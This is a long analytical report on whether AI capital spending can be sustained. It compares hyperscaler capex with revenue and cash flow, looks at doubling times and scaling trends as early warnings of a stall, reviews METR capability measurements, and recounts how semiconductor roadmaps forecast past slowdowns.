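Life is how many years the equipment lasts, and return is the yearly profit investors want on its purchase price. Margin is the share of revenue left after running costs such as staff and electricity, but before depreciation.

Suppose a company spends $100 on equipment that lasts five years, and its investors want a 10% return. Depreciation is $20 a year and the return is $10, so the company needs $30 a year after running costs. At a 50% margin, that takes $60 of revenue a year. The formula slightly overstates the revenue needed, because investors get part of their money back each year and no longer need a return on that part. The last column of the table allows for this.

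| Asset life | Depreciation per year | Required revenue per year | If investors want a return only on money not yet repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $33 | $87 | $80 |
| 4 years | $25 | $70 | $63 |
| 5 years | $20 | $60 | $53 |
| 6 years | $17 | $53 | $46 |
| 15 years | $7 | $33 | $26 |

Investors such as Michael Burry argue that servers last three to four years, not the five to six that hyperscalers assume, according to the financial data firm FactSet (2026). Shortening server life from six years to three would raise required revenue by 63%. So far, rental and resale prices for Nvidia's older chips support the longer estimate, though partly because computing capacity is scarce. FactSet also expects servers and processors to make up about 60% of hyperscaler capex in 2026. If that equipment lasts five years and the rest lasts 15, each $100 of capex requires about $49 of revenue a year.

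A fully rented data center can roughly pay for itself. If it costs $37 billion per gigawatt, the rough figure used earlier, then depreciation, electricity and a 10% return come to about $9.9 billion a year per gigawatt, just under the $10 billion to $12 billion of rent. The companies that rent it also have salaries and other costs, so they need to collect much more than the rent from their own customers.

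### Sequoia's question, then and now

In September 2023 David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia estimated that AI needed to generate $200 billion of revenue to justify a year's spending on chips and data centers. Nvidia was selling about $50 billion of data-center chips a year. Cahn doubled that to cover energy and other data-center costs, then doubled it again to give the chips' users a 50% margin. He generously assumed the industry would earn $75 billion, which left a shortfall of $125 billion. In June 2024, with Nvidia's sales heading for $150 billion a year, the same method gave a requirement of $600 billion and a shortfall of about $500 billion.

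Capital spending kept growing quickly after both warnings. FactSet puts the five hyperscalers' spending on processors and servers at $380 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. By Cahn's method, that would require roughly $1.5 trillion in AI revenue to justify.

Cahn's figure is the revenue that chips bought in one year must generate over their whole life. Comparing it with a single year's revenue is fair only if chip purchases are steady. When purchases double in a year, most chips have had little time to generate revenue, so the comparison overstates the gap.

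Required revenue avoids this problem because it covers all the equipment bought so far. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates that global AI investment will reach $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in total since 2022. The estimate counts only hyperscaler capex above its 2022 level and leaves out leased equipment that another company may already have counted. At $60 of annual revenue for every $100 invested, the $1.8 trillion requires about $1.1 trillion of revenue a year. The $800 billion spent by the end of 2025 requires $480 billion a year, and most of the equipment it bought should be running by now.

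Actual AI revenue is harder to add up, because the same dollar can be counted twice. Suppose customers pay an AI laboratory $100 and the laboratory pays a cloud company $60 for computing. Adding the two companies' revenue gives $160, although customers paid only $100. If the laboratory instead spends $150 on computing, using investors' money for the rest, the cloud company's revenue alone is more than customers paid.

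Counting only cloud revenue removes most of the overlap. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports a Synergy Research Group estimate that the cloud infrastructure market was worth $167.7 billion in the third quarter, about a third of it specific to AI. At that rate, AI-specific cloud revenue is roughly $220 billion a year. This figure still includes some double counting, since Synergy counts the platforms of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as companies that rent computing to them, but it leaves out the extra advertising that Google and Meta sell because of AI.

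Synergy may also define AI broadly. Amazon said in July that its AI cloud business had passed $25 billion in yearly revenue, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026). That is about a seventh of Amazon Web Services' (AWS) current revenue, rather than a third.

On these figures, AI cloud revenue is a little under half of what is needed for the equipment bought by the end of 2025, and about a fifth of what will be needed for all the equipment bought by the end of 2026. Goldman Sachs' forecasts for the next two years imply total investment of about $5 trillion by the end of 2028, if world output grows 5% a year in dollars. That investment would require about $3 trillion of revenue a year, almost 14 times the current figure. Revenue would have to multiply by 3.2 each year to reach that level by the end of 2028, or by 2.2 each year to reach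 it by the end of 2029.

AI revenue may be growing that fast already. The whole cloud market grew 55% over the past year. If the non-AI part grew 20% to 30%, AI cloud revenue must have grown 2.5-fold to 3.7-fold. But sustaining that growth for another two or three years would be much harder, because $3 trillion is about 2.4% of the world's output.

### When capex passed operating cash flow

In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the five hyperscalers' capital spending with their operating cash flow, using company filings since spring 2023. Capital spending was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, so spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend in a different quarter shifted that date within the range of the second to fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonal swings delayed it by about a quarter. Epoch AI presented this as an extrapolation,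 not a full forecast.

The companies' third-quarter results allow a test. The table's figures for Amazon and Meta come from their releases (Amazon, 2026; Meta, 2026). Alphabet's come from ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Microsoft's capex comes from 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), and its free cash flow from CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Missing figures were calculated by addition or subtraction.

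| Company and period | Operating cash flow | Cash capex | Free cash flow | Capex over operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 12 months to September | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion | 125% |
| Alphabet, third quarter | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | 121% |
| Meta, third quarter | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | 106% |
| Microsoft, third quarter | $58.0 billion | $39.4 billion | +$18.6 billion | 68% |

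Press reports give conflicting figures for Amazon, partly because some articles give its 12-month cash outflow alongside a single quarter's capex. Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times, puts free cash flow for the quarter alone at −$33.5 billion. That fits the company's 12-month figures. CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) puts the outflow for the 12 months to June at $7.6 billion, so the latest quarter must have been $34.8 billion worse than the same quarter of 2025.

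Based on the Finance.ua figure, the four companies' combined capex was about 115% of their operating cash flow, a gap of about $26 billion. Including Oracle, whose fiscal quarters don't match the calendar, would widen the gap. Its capex reached 174% of operating cash flow in its last fiscal year, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026).

Epoch AI's projection for the group was right, but its dates for Alphabet and Meta were too late. Its trends had Alphabet's free cash flow turning negative in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of 2027. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Alphabet's has now been negative for two consecutive quarters, and Meta's turned negative a year earlier than projected. One reason is faster growth in capex. Finance.ua puts the four companies' total at $207 billion, including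 some leases, up 83% from $113 billion a year earlier, though part of the increase paid for more expensive memory.

Microsoft's surplus was partly luck, because some capacity from outside suppliers arrived late and kept its spending below the planned $50 billion. Even if it had spent the full $50 billion in cash, it would have had about $8 billion left.

The four companies could return to a surplus in the fourth quarter, when Amazon collects a lot of cash from holiday shopping. But they plan to spend another $232 billion, so their operating cash flow would have to rise by more than 25% from the third quarter.

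### Faster cloud growth and falling share prices

Cloud revenue grew unusually fast in the same quarter, by 39% at AWS, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Part of Google's growth came from selling TPU systems to other data-center operators. Those sales are capital spending for the buyers, so they don't show that anyone is earning money by using the chips.

Together, the three cloud businesses took in about $39 billion more revenue than in the same quarter of 2025, or $157 billion more at a yearly rate. The five hyperscalers spent about $490 billion on capex in the year to May, according to FactSet. At $60 of new revenue for every $100 of capex, that spending would require $294 billion of new revenue, and cloud growth supplied just over half of it. This comparison understates the return for Meta and Google, which use many of their chips to improve advertising and search. But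 it also counts cloud revenue that comes from AI laboratories spending their investors' money, which makes the result look too favorable.

The cloud businesses are also very profitable. AWS kept 39% of its revenue as operating profit, and Google Cloud's operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. The cost of data centers still under construction will count against profits later, because companies start depreciating a data center only when it is ready for use.

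Investors mostly reacted badly. Alphabet's shares fell 12% the next day, their worst one-day fall ever, and Amazon's fell as much as 7% in after-hours trading. Meta's fell more than 7%, according to finanzen.at's *Should Investors Buy the Meta Platforms Dip?* (2026), while Microsoft's rose. Together, the four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value, according to Finance.ua.

The only company with a surplus was also the only one whose shares rose, but capital spending may not be the only reason, because Alphabet and Amazon had other bad news. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its investments, and growth in clicks on Google ads slowed to 8%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Amazon's advertising sales missed forecasts, and its outlook for the holiday quarter was weak.

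### How long outside money can fill the gap

For now, the companies can easily raise what they need. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of bonds during the quarter. That total was four and a half times its shortfall in free cash flow. Meta had $82 billion of cash and securities at the end of September.

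New debt has grown from 9% of hyperscalers' capital spending in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the year to mid-2026, according to FactSet. Total debt is still no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation at all of the five companies except Oracle. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk, and Oracle has since promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional AI financing through fiscal 2030.

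The gap would soon become much harder to fill if both of Epoch AI's trends continued. Suppose capex and operating cash flow are both $700 billion a year, about four times the third-quarter cash flow of the four companies in the table.

| Years after the crossover | Operating cash flow | Capex | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 billion | $700 billion | $0 |
| 1 | $860 billion | $1,190 billion | $330 billion |
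| 2 | $1,060 billion | $2,020 billion | $960 billion |

In June Alphabet arranged to sell $84.75 billion of shares, the largest such deal ever by a listed company. By the second year, the group would need the equivalent of 11 of those deals a year. Capex therefore probably can't keep growing 70% a year beyond 2028 unless AI makes operating cash flow grow much faster than 23% a year.

Meta seems to be preparing for a large gap. It will create a new class of non-voting shares in January, partly to raise capital. It may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026).

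Companies have also promised money they haven't yet spent. Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031. According to FactSet, the five hyperscalers have about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that don't yet appear as debts in their accounts. These commitments make a sudden fall in spending less likely but would make a bust more damaging.

### Plans and forecasts for 2027

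Amazon expects its capex to be "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026. It plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Meta hasn't finished its budget but expects to keep investing aggressively. Microsoft cut its plan for calendar 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion, but it attributed low third-quarter spending to late deliveries and expects to spend $50 billion in the following quarter. It expects positive cash flow for the fiscal year to June 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*. Oracle expects its capex to peak this fiscal year and next.

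Analysts expect capex growth to slow sharply. The estimates FactSet collected in July have the five companies' capex rising from a little over $690 billion in fiscal 2026 to a little over $900 billion in fiscal 2028, or about 14% a year, compared with 70%. Capex would then grow more slowly than operating cash flow has recently, so the gap would start to close.

Those estimates are probably too low. Between January and July, analysts raised their forecast of the largest cloud companies' 2026 spending from about $485 billion to $730 billion, according to a Reuters analysis reported by The Next Web. FactSet's growth figures imply that 2025 capex was about $380 billion, so the January forecast implied growth of about a quarter. The companies' plans now imply growth of well over 70%. Goldman Sachs' strategists also consider the 2027 consensus too conservative. The hyperscaler totals leave out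 SpaceX, which plans to raise its spending from $88 billion this year to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua.

### How earlier gaps ended

In April 2025 the research firm Futuriom told investors to expect hyperscaler capex to fall 20% to 30% in 2026. Jander (2025) explained in *Why Hyperscaler Capex Could Drop in 2026* that five large companies, including Alibaba but not Oracle, were about to spend 22% of revenue on capex, compared with 11% to 16% in the previous four years. Returning to 16% would cut capex by 27% if revenue stayed the same.

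The ratio of capex to revenue moved further from its old average instead. Jander (2026), in *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising*, found that capex at four of the companies grew by an average of 60% in 2025 while revenue grew 16.5%, and that their plans for 2026 implied capex growth of 80%. Futuriom had assumed that the old ratio was normal, but these companies were moving into a business that needs far more equipment for each dollar of sales. Including Cahn's two warnings, comparing capex with revenue has produced three false alarms in three years, although all three concern the same boom.

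The telecom carrier WorldCom spent about 150% of its operating cash flow on capital expenditure in 2000, according to its original accounts, which later proved fraudulent.

| Capex above operating cash flow | What happened to capex | What happened to the business |
|---|---|---|
| WorldCom, 2000 | Fell in 2001 | Bankrupt in 2002 |
| Tesla, 2017 | Fell by more than half in two years | Car deliveries more than tripled |
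| Amazon, year to June 2022 | Fell about 15% by September 2023, then reached new records | Sales and profits grew |
| US electric utilities, since the late 2010s | Kept rising | Stable |

Amazon's closing of an earlier gap is the most relevant success. Its free cash flow was −$23.5 billion in the 12 months to June 2022 (IBTimes UK, *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow*, 2026). By September 2024, it had risen to +$47.7 billion (Amazon, 2024), after operating cash flow roughly tripled. But Amazon had also temporarily cut spending, mainly on warehouses.

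Capex fell within about a year in three of the four cases, yet only WorldCom failed. Negative free cash flow therefore seems to be a fair sign that spending growth will slow, but it doesn't reliably signal that customers will stop wanting the product. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, and they are biased towards well-known companies that ran into trouble. Utilities have kept borrowing for years because regulators let them charge customers enough to repay the debt. AI companies have no such guarantee, so they depend more on lenders' confidence.

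Goldman Sachs looks for signs of a slowdown in other data, such as imports of chipmaking equipment into Taiwan and South Korea, memory prices and the cost of renting AI chips. In August, all of its indicators were near the top of their range since 2022, which is good evidence that spending will keep growing in the near term. But AI capital spending has boomed throughout that period, so nobody knows whether these indicators would fall well before a bust.

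## Lengthening doubling times and falling returns as early signals

Analysts can also look for a stall in the growth trends themselves, because a quantity takes longer to double when its growth slows. The doubling time in years is:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(yearly growth factor)

Sales of AI computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, so they double every 0.76 years, or about nine months.

Doubling times measured over short periods are often misleading. Epoch AI found that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Doubling every quarter would mean 16-fold growth in a year, but part of the increase came from a switch to more powerful chips, which Broadcom can't repeat every quarter.

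Measurement errors also matter more over short periods. Suppose a quantity really doubles every nine months, and each measurement could be off by up to 20%.

| Time between two measurements | Doubling time an analyst could find |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 to 73 months |
| 1 year | 6 to 16 months |
| 3 years | 8 to 11 months |

The trend in record computing power at a single site is based on only ten data points. Epoch AI refitted it 1,000 times, randomly varying the points' sizes and dates within plausible errors. The doubling time was seven months in the original data, but ranged from about five to ten months in 90% of these simulations. An increase from seven months to nine would therefore be weak evidence of a slowdown.

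The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting date. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarizes an Epoch AI estimate that starts in 2022, while the nine-month figure starts in 2024. The first covers total capacity and the second covers new sales, but much of the difference probably comes from the 2023 boom, which only the first includes.

### Why a logistic slowdown is hard to see early

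Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Logistic growth looks almost the same at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling:

growth rate = starting growth rate × (1 − size/ceiling)

Hubbert's oil forecast used the same relationship. At 10% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90% of its starting value, so the doubling time is only about 11% longer than at the start.

| Share of ceiling reached | Doubling time compared with the start | Doublings left |
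|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05x | 4.3 |
| 10% | 1.11x | 3.3 |
| 25% | 1.33x | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2x | 1.0 |
| 75% | 4x | 0.4 |
| 90% | 10x | 0.2 |

If the doubling time was nine months at the start, it is ten months at 10% of the ceiling. Even three years of data with 20% errors would not be enough to detect that change reliably. The quantity reaches half its ceiling a little over two years later. By then the doubling time is 18 months and the slowdown is obvious, but the quantity can double only once more.

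Estimating the ceiling from early data is just as hard. In the same example, the doubling time is 9.5 months at 5% of the ceiling and 10 months at 10%, so an error of about two weeks in the measured doubling time could double or halve the estimated ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve to AI progress.

Real trends don't have to follow a logistic curve. Processor clock speeds stopped rising with almost no slowdown beforehand. Other trends slow once and then grow steadily at the new rate. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years, and transistor counts roughly kept to that pace for the next four decades.

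### Chips, supercomputers and genomes

In July 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that the company's last two moves to a new chip generation had taken closer to two and a half years than two. He expected the next generation, 10 nanometers, in the second half of 2017. Intel didn't sell it in large volumes until 2019, about five years after the previous generation.

Intel's problems were partly its own, since TSMC began mass-producing 7-nanometer chips in 2018 and 5-nanometer chips in 2020. But TSMC, the leading manufacturer, then slowed too, taking about two and a half years to reach 3 nanometers and another three to reach 2 nanometers. AI computing power kept growing quickly because companies bought more chips and designers used them better.

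The Top500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers on a standard test. These doubling times come from its June editions.

| Period | All 500 computers combined | The 500th computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–2008 | 14 months | 13 months |
| 2008–2013 | 14 months | 18 months |
| 2013–2023 | 26 months | 28 months |

The performance of the 500th-ranked computer began to fall behind its old trend five years before the list's combined performance did, because a few very large new machines kept the total growing. Owners were also keeping their computers longer, which slowed growth across the whole list. But most AI companies don't submit their computers, so the list's growth slowed while AI computing was booming elsewhere.

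Genome sequencing slowed much more abruptly. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7 million in October 2007 to $7,700 in October 2011, halving every five months. Over the next three and a half years it fell only to $4,200. New machines then helped to cut it to about $1,400 by July 2015, so the slowdown did not mean the cost had reached a floor. It then took almost seven years to fall to $525.

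A similar reversal happened with AI chips. Epoch AI finds that their performance per dollar hardly improved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

A lasting increase in doubling time is by definition already a stall, so it is useful as a warning only if small increases tend to come before larger ones.

| Early slowdown | What followed |
|---|---|
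| Transistor counts, by 1975 | Steady growth for four decades |
| The 500th supercomputer, from 2008 | The whole list slowed from 2013 |
| Intel's chip generations, 2012–2014 | The next generation took five years |
| Sequencing cost, 2011–2015 | A sudden fall, then slow progress |
| AI chip performance per dollar, 2023–2024 | Recovery with the next generation |
| Sales of AI computing power, after 2023 | Roughly steady growth so far |

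Only two of the six slowdowns clearly led to a worse one two to five years later. The sample is small and selective, but it suggests waiting at least one full product generation before calling a slowdown a stall.

The size of the largest data center may soon give another false alarm. Epoch AI expects no data center to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so the record could look flat for about a year. It expects growth to return to trend around the start of 2028, when two much larger sites are due to be finished.

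### Longer lead times as a reason to expect a slowdown

A slowdown is easier to predict if its cause is already known. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Epoch AI, 2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that larger AI projects would take longer to build, which would slow the growth of computing power. They assumed that investors would increase spending about tenfold at a time and wait to see the returns before paying for the next increase.

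| Main constraint | A laboratory's investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
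| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From these estimates, Edelman and Ho concluded that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI was then using more than $15 billion worth of computing, which they estimated was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. The delay is about five years because they let the extra waits accumulate. Adding a year only once per tenfold increase would delay the cluster by about two years, since going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two such increases.

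They also expected training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, as laboratories devoted more of their chips to training. Growth in total computing could therefore slow before growth in the largest training runs does.

So far, their lead times look about right, but the slowdown has not happened. Epoch AI puts the typical time to build a gigawatt data center at 2.1 years, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years. The expected lead time for Meta's Hyperion data center, one of their longest examples, has shortened. They expected it in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch now expects it to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

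OpenAI has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The 2.2-fold figure measures dollars, and a dollar buys more computing each year, so the two aren't directly comparable. But OpenAI's growth is also faster in dollars, since it has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

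The main weakness in the argument was probably the assumption that investors would wait to see returns before funding the next project. Companies have ordered new data centers before seeing what the last ones earn, so long projects overlap. That avoids the delay as long as funding is easy to get. If lenders insisted on seeing returns first, the lead times in the table would matter much more. Edelman and Ho also acknowledged that the effect could be half as large as they estimated. The trillion-dollar forecast can't be tested for several years.

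### Falling returns when the scaling law still holds

Each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the last, even when a scaling law holds perfectly. In the corrected Chinchilla formula given earlier, each increase removes about a third of the avoidable loss, the part above the minimum that no model can beat. If the avoidable loss starts at 90 units, it falls to 60, then 40, then about 27. The gains shrink from 30 units to 20 to about 13, although the share removed stays the same.

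If the next tenfold increase cut the loss only from 60 to 55, or by 8% instead of a third, that would be a break in the law. Running out of text could cause such a break. In the earlier example of a fixed dataset, the third tenfold increase removes only about 11% of the avoidable loss.

Developers can check for a break in the scaling trend by training a series of small models, using them to predict a large model's loss, and comparing the prediction with the actual loss. Companies rarely publish these figures for their best models, so outsiders usually can't make this check and often rely on benchmark scores instead. Those scores have a maximum, so they can level off even while models keep improving.

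Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The curve reaches 90% at about 1e25 FLOP and flattens near 95%. Its slope is about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute at 1e25 FLOP, but only about three at 1e26. Shukla concluded that scale alone was no longer the path to human-level AI.

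The fit can't support that conclusion, because Shukla anchored the curve to just two models and because a test score has to flatten near its maximum however capable models become. Going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, and so does going from 95% to 97.5%, but the second improvement adds half as many percentage points. The fit does show that MMLU-Pro was becoming a poor measure of further progress.

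### What slower computing would do to capabilities

METR measures AI capabilities with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model is expected to have a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes an expert two hours.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a slowdown in computing would affect these horizons. In their model, computing helps in two ways, by training larger models and by running the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Both horizons and OpenAI's research computing had grown at roughly constant rates, which in this model implies:

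future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Growth rates here are measured on a logarithmic scale, so if compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, the doubling time of compute would rise from six months to 12. The doubling time of the horizons would also double.

They then applied this to OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its computing spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. A model with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years instead of four, because models reach that milestone later and more of the progress towards it happens after spending growth has slowed.

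The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models and found that horizons rose steadily with training compute but levelled off somewhat at the top. If the forecast allows for that levelling off, the delay before models can do week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

Their main results also assume that computing, rather than research labor, limits progress in algorithms. When they included human researchers, halving the growth of computing reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation doesn't cover AI systems that do much of the research. If those systems can find better algorithms without much more computing, the delays would be shorter.

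### Are capabilities improving more slowly?

METR's time horizons had been doubling faster in the most recent years, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The "new tasks" figure for 2019 uses old estimates for the earliest models, and METR corrected a modelling error after publishing all these results. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, mainly by lowering the estimates for GPT-4 and raising those for newer models. A small change in the trend could therefore result from the test itself.

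By then, the tests were also becoming too easy. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new set nearly saturated, and by May METR considered any horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable. When a model solves almost every task, its horizon estimate depends on a few of the hardest ones, and a much better model may score only slightly higher. The trend could then appear to flatten while capabilities kept improving.

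In early 2026 a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer expand as quickly. There is little sign of a slowdown yet. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. The full title of its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment. AI models also designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful.

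The Epoch Capabilities Index is less likely to flatten for lack of hard questions, because it combines many benchmarks. Its scores don't double, so a slowdown would appear as fewer points gained each year. Epoch AI finds that scores have risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's score shows no slowdown.

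Progress at Anthropic may even be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark index Anthropic uses, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data, was confident that faster growth in computing wasn't the cause and thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the acceleration. If so, capabilities don't depend on computing growth as simply as Whitfill and colleagues assumed.

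That estimate is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index favors tasks that are easy to verify, and earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out, but they cover only a short period.

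The best argument for a slowdown comes from work inside AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied. Shorter task lengths are unsurprising because real work is messier than a benchmark, but slower growth is more worrying. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend. If the gap kept widening for another year or two, it would be better evidence of a stall in useful capabilities than a flattening benchmark score.

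## How well industry roadmaps foresaw stalls

Engineers often know about an obstacle before it slows a trend, and some industries publish what they know in a technology roadmap, which lists the improvements the industry needs, when it needs them and which problems are unsolved. The best-known roadmap covered computer chips for more than two decades, long enough to check many of its forecasts.

### How chipmakers wrote their roadmap

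The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade group, organized the first National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS) in 1992. *International Technology Roadmaps* describes the roadmap as the work of hundreds of scientists and engineers from industry, universities and government. In 1998 the association invited Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to take part, and the NTRS became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) replaced it in 2016.

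For the 2001 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, 839 volunteers, more than half of them from chipmakers, set targets up to 15 years ahead. They colored a target white if manufacturers were already refining a solution, yellow if they knew of one that would work in a factory, and red if nobody knew of one. They warned readers that treating every number as certain, regardless of its color, would be a serious mistake.

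The roadmap was partly a plan. Its contributors assumed that the cost of a transistor had to keep falling 29% a year, then asked what that would take. A coordinating committee set the main targets, partly to offset the caution of the specialists writing each chapter. Shared dates were useful because each chip generation needs new machines, materials and test equipment at about the same time, and a supplier that is ready two years early has no customers.

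### Forecasts and outcomes

| Item | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 2001: 11.5 GHz in 2010, 28.8 GHz in 2016 | 4 to 5 GHz in 2016 | Missed the stall |
| Supply voltage | 2001: 0.4 volts in 2016 | About 1 volt | Missed the stall |
| Transistors per square centimeter | 2001: 2.9 billion in 2016 | 1.6 to 2.5 billion | Fairly accurate |
| "Red Brick Wall" that could block further shrinking | 1999: by 2005; 2001: as early as 2003 | Transistors kept shrinking | False alarm |
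| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | 2003: an option for the 2010 generation | Volume production in 2019 | Delay |
| 450-millimeter wafers | 2001: 2013; 2003: 2011 to 2012 | Never reached production | Delay, then abandoned |

The voltage error explains most of the clock-speed error, because a processor's power rises with the square of its voltage. The 2001 edition allowed a processor 288 watts in 2016, at 28.8 GHz and 0.4 volts. At 1 volt, the same chip would have used 1,800 watts. To stay within 288 watts, it would have had to slow to 4.6 GHz (28.8 × 0.4²), close to what processors achieved.

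*Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a forum analysis of successive roadmap editions, found that forecasts of clock speed and voltage stayed far too optimistic until 2007. Three years after Intel cancelled its 4 GHz Pentium, the 2007 edition cut expected growth in clock speed from 17% to 8% a year and added a processor's maximum power to its list of limits.

The density forecast did much better. *Looking to the Future* (2016) gives Nvidia's P100 graphics chip as an example of what the industry could make that year. It had 15 billion transistors on 610 square millimeters, or about 2.5 billion per square centimeter. Intel's largest server processor of 2016 had about 1.6 billion per square centimeter. The roadmap had density doubling every three years, so these chips put the industry between eight months and two and a half years behind a forecast made 15 years earlier.

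### Why optical lithography outlived its forecasts

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask. The finest lines they can print in one exposure are roughly:

half-pitch = 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and it can't exceed the refractive index of whatever is between the lens and the wafer. Air has an index of 1, so a laser with a wavelength of 193 nanometers can't print a half-pitch below about 48 nanometers.

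In the early 2000s the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) projected that optical lithography would remain the main method through the 65-nanometer generation. *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography*, in Optics & Photonics News, quotes an expert who said in 2002 that the 45-nanometer generation would require a new technology, such as EUV or electron beams, unless somebody invented a significantly different way to use optical lithography.

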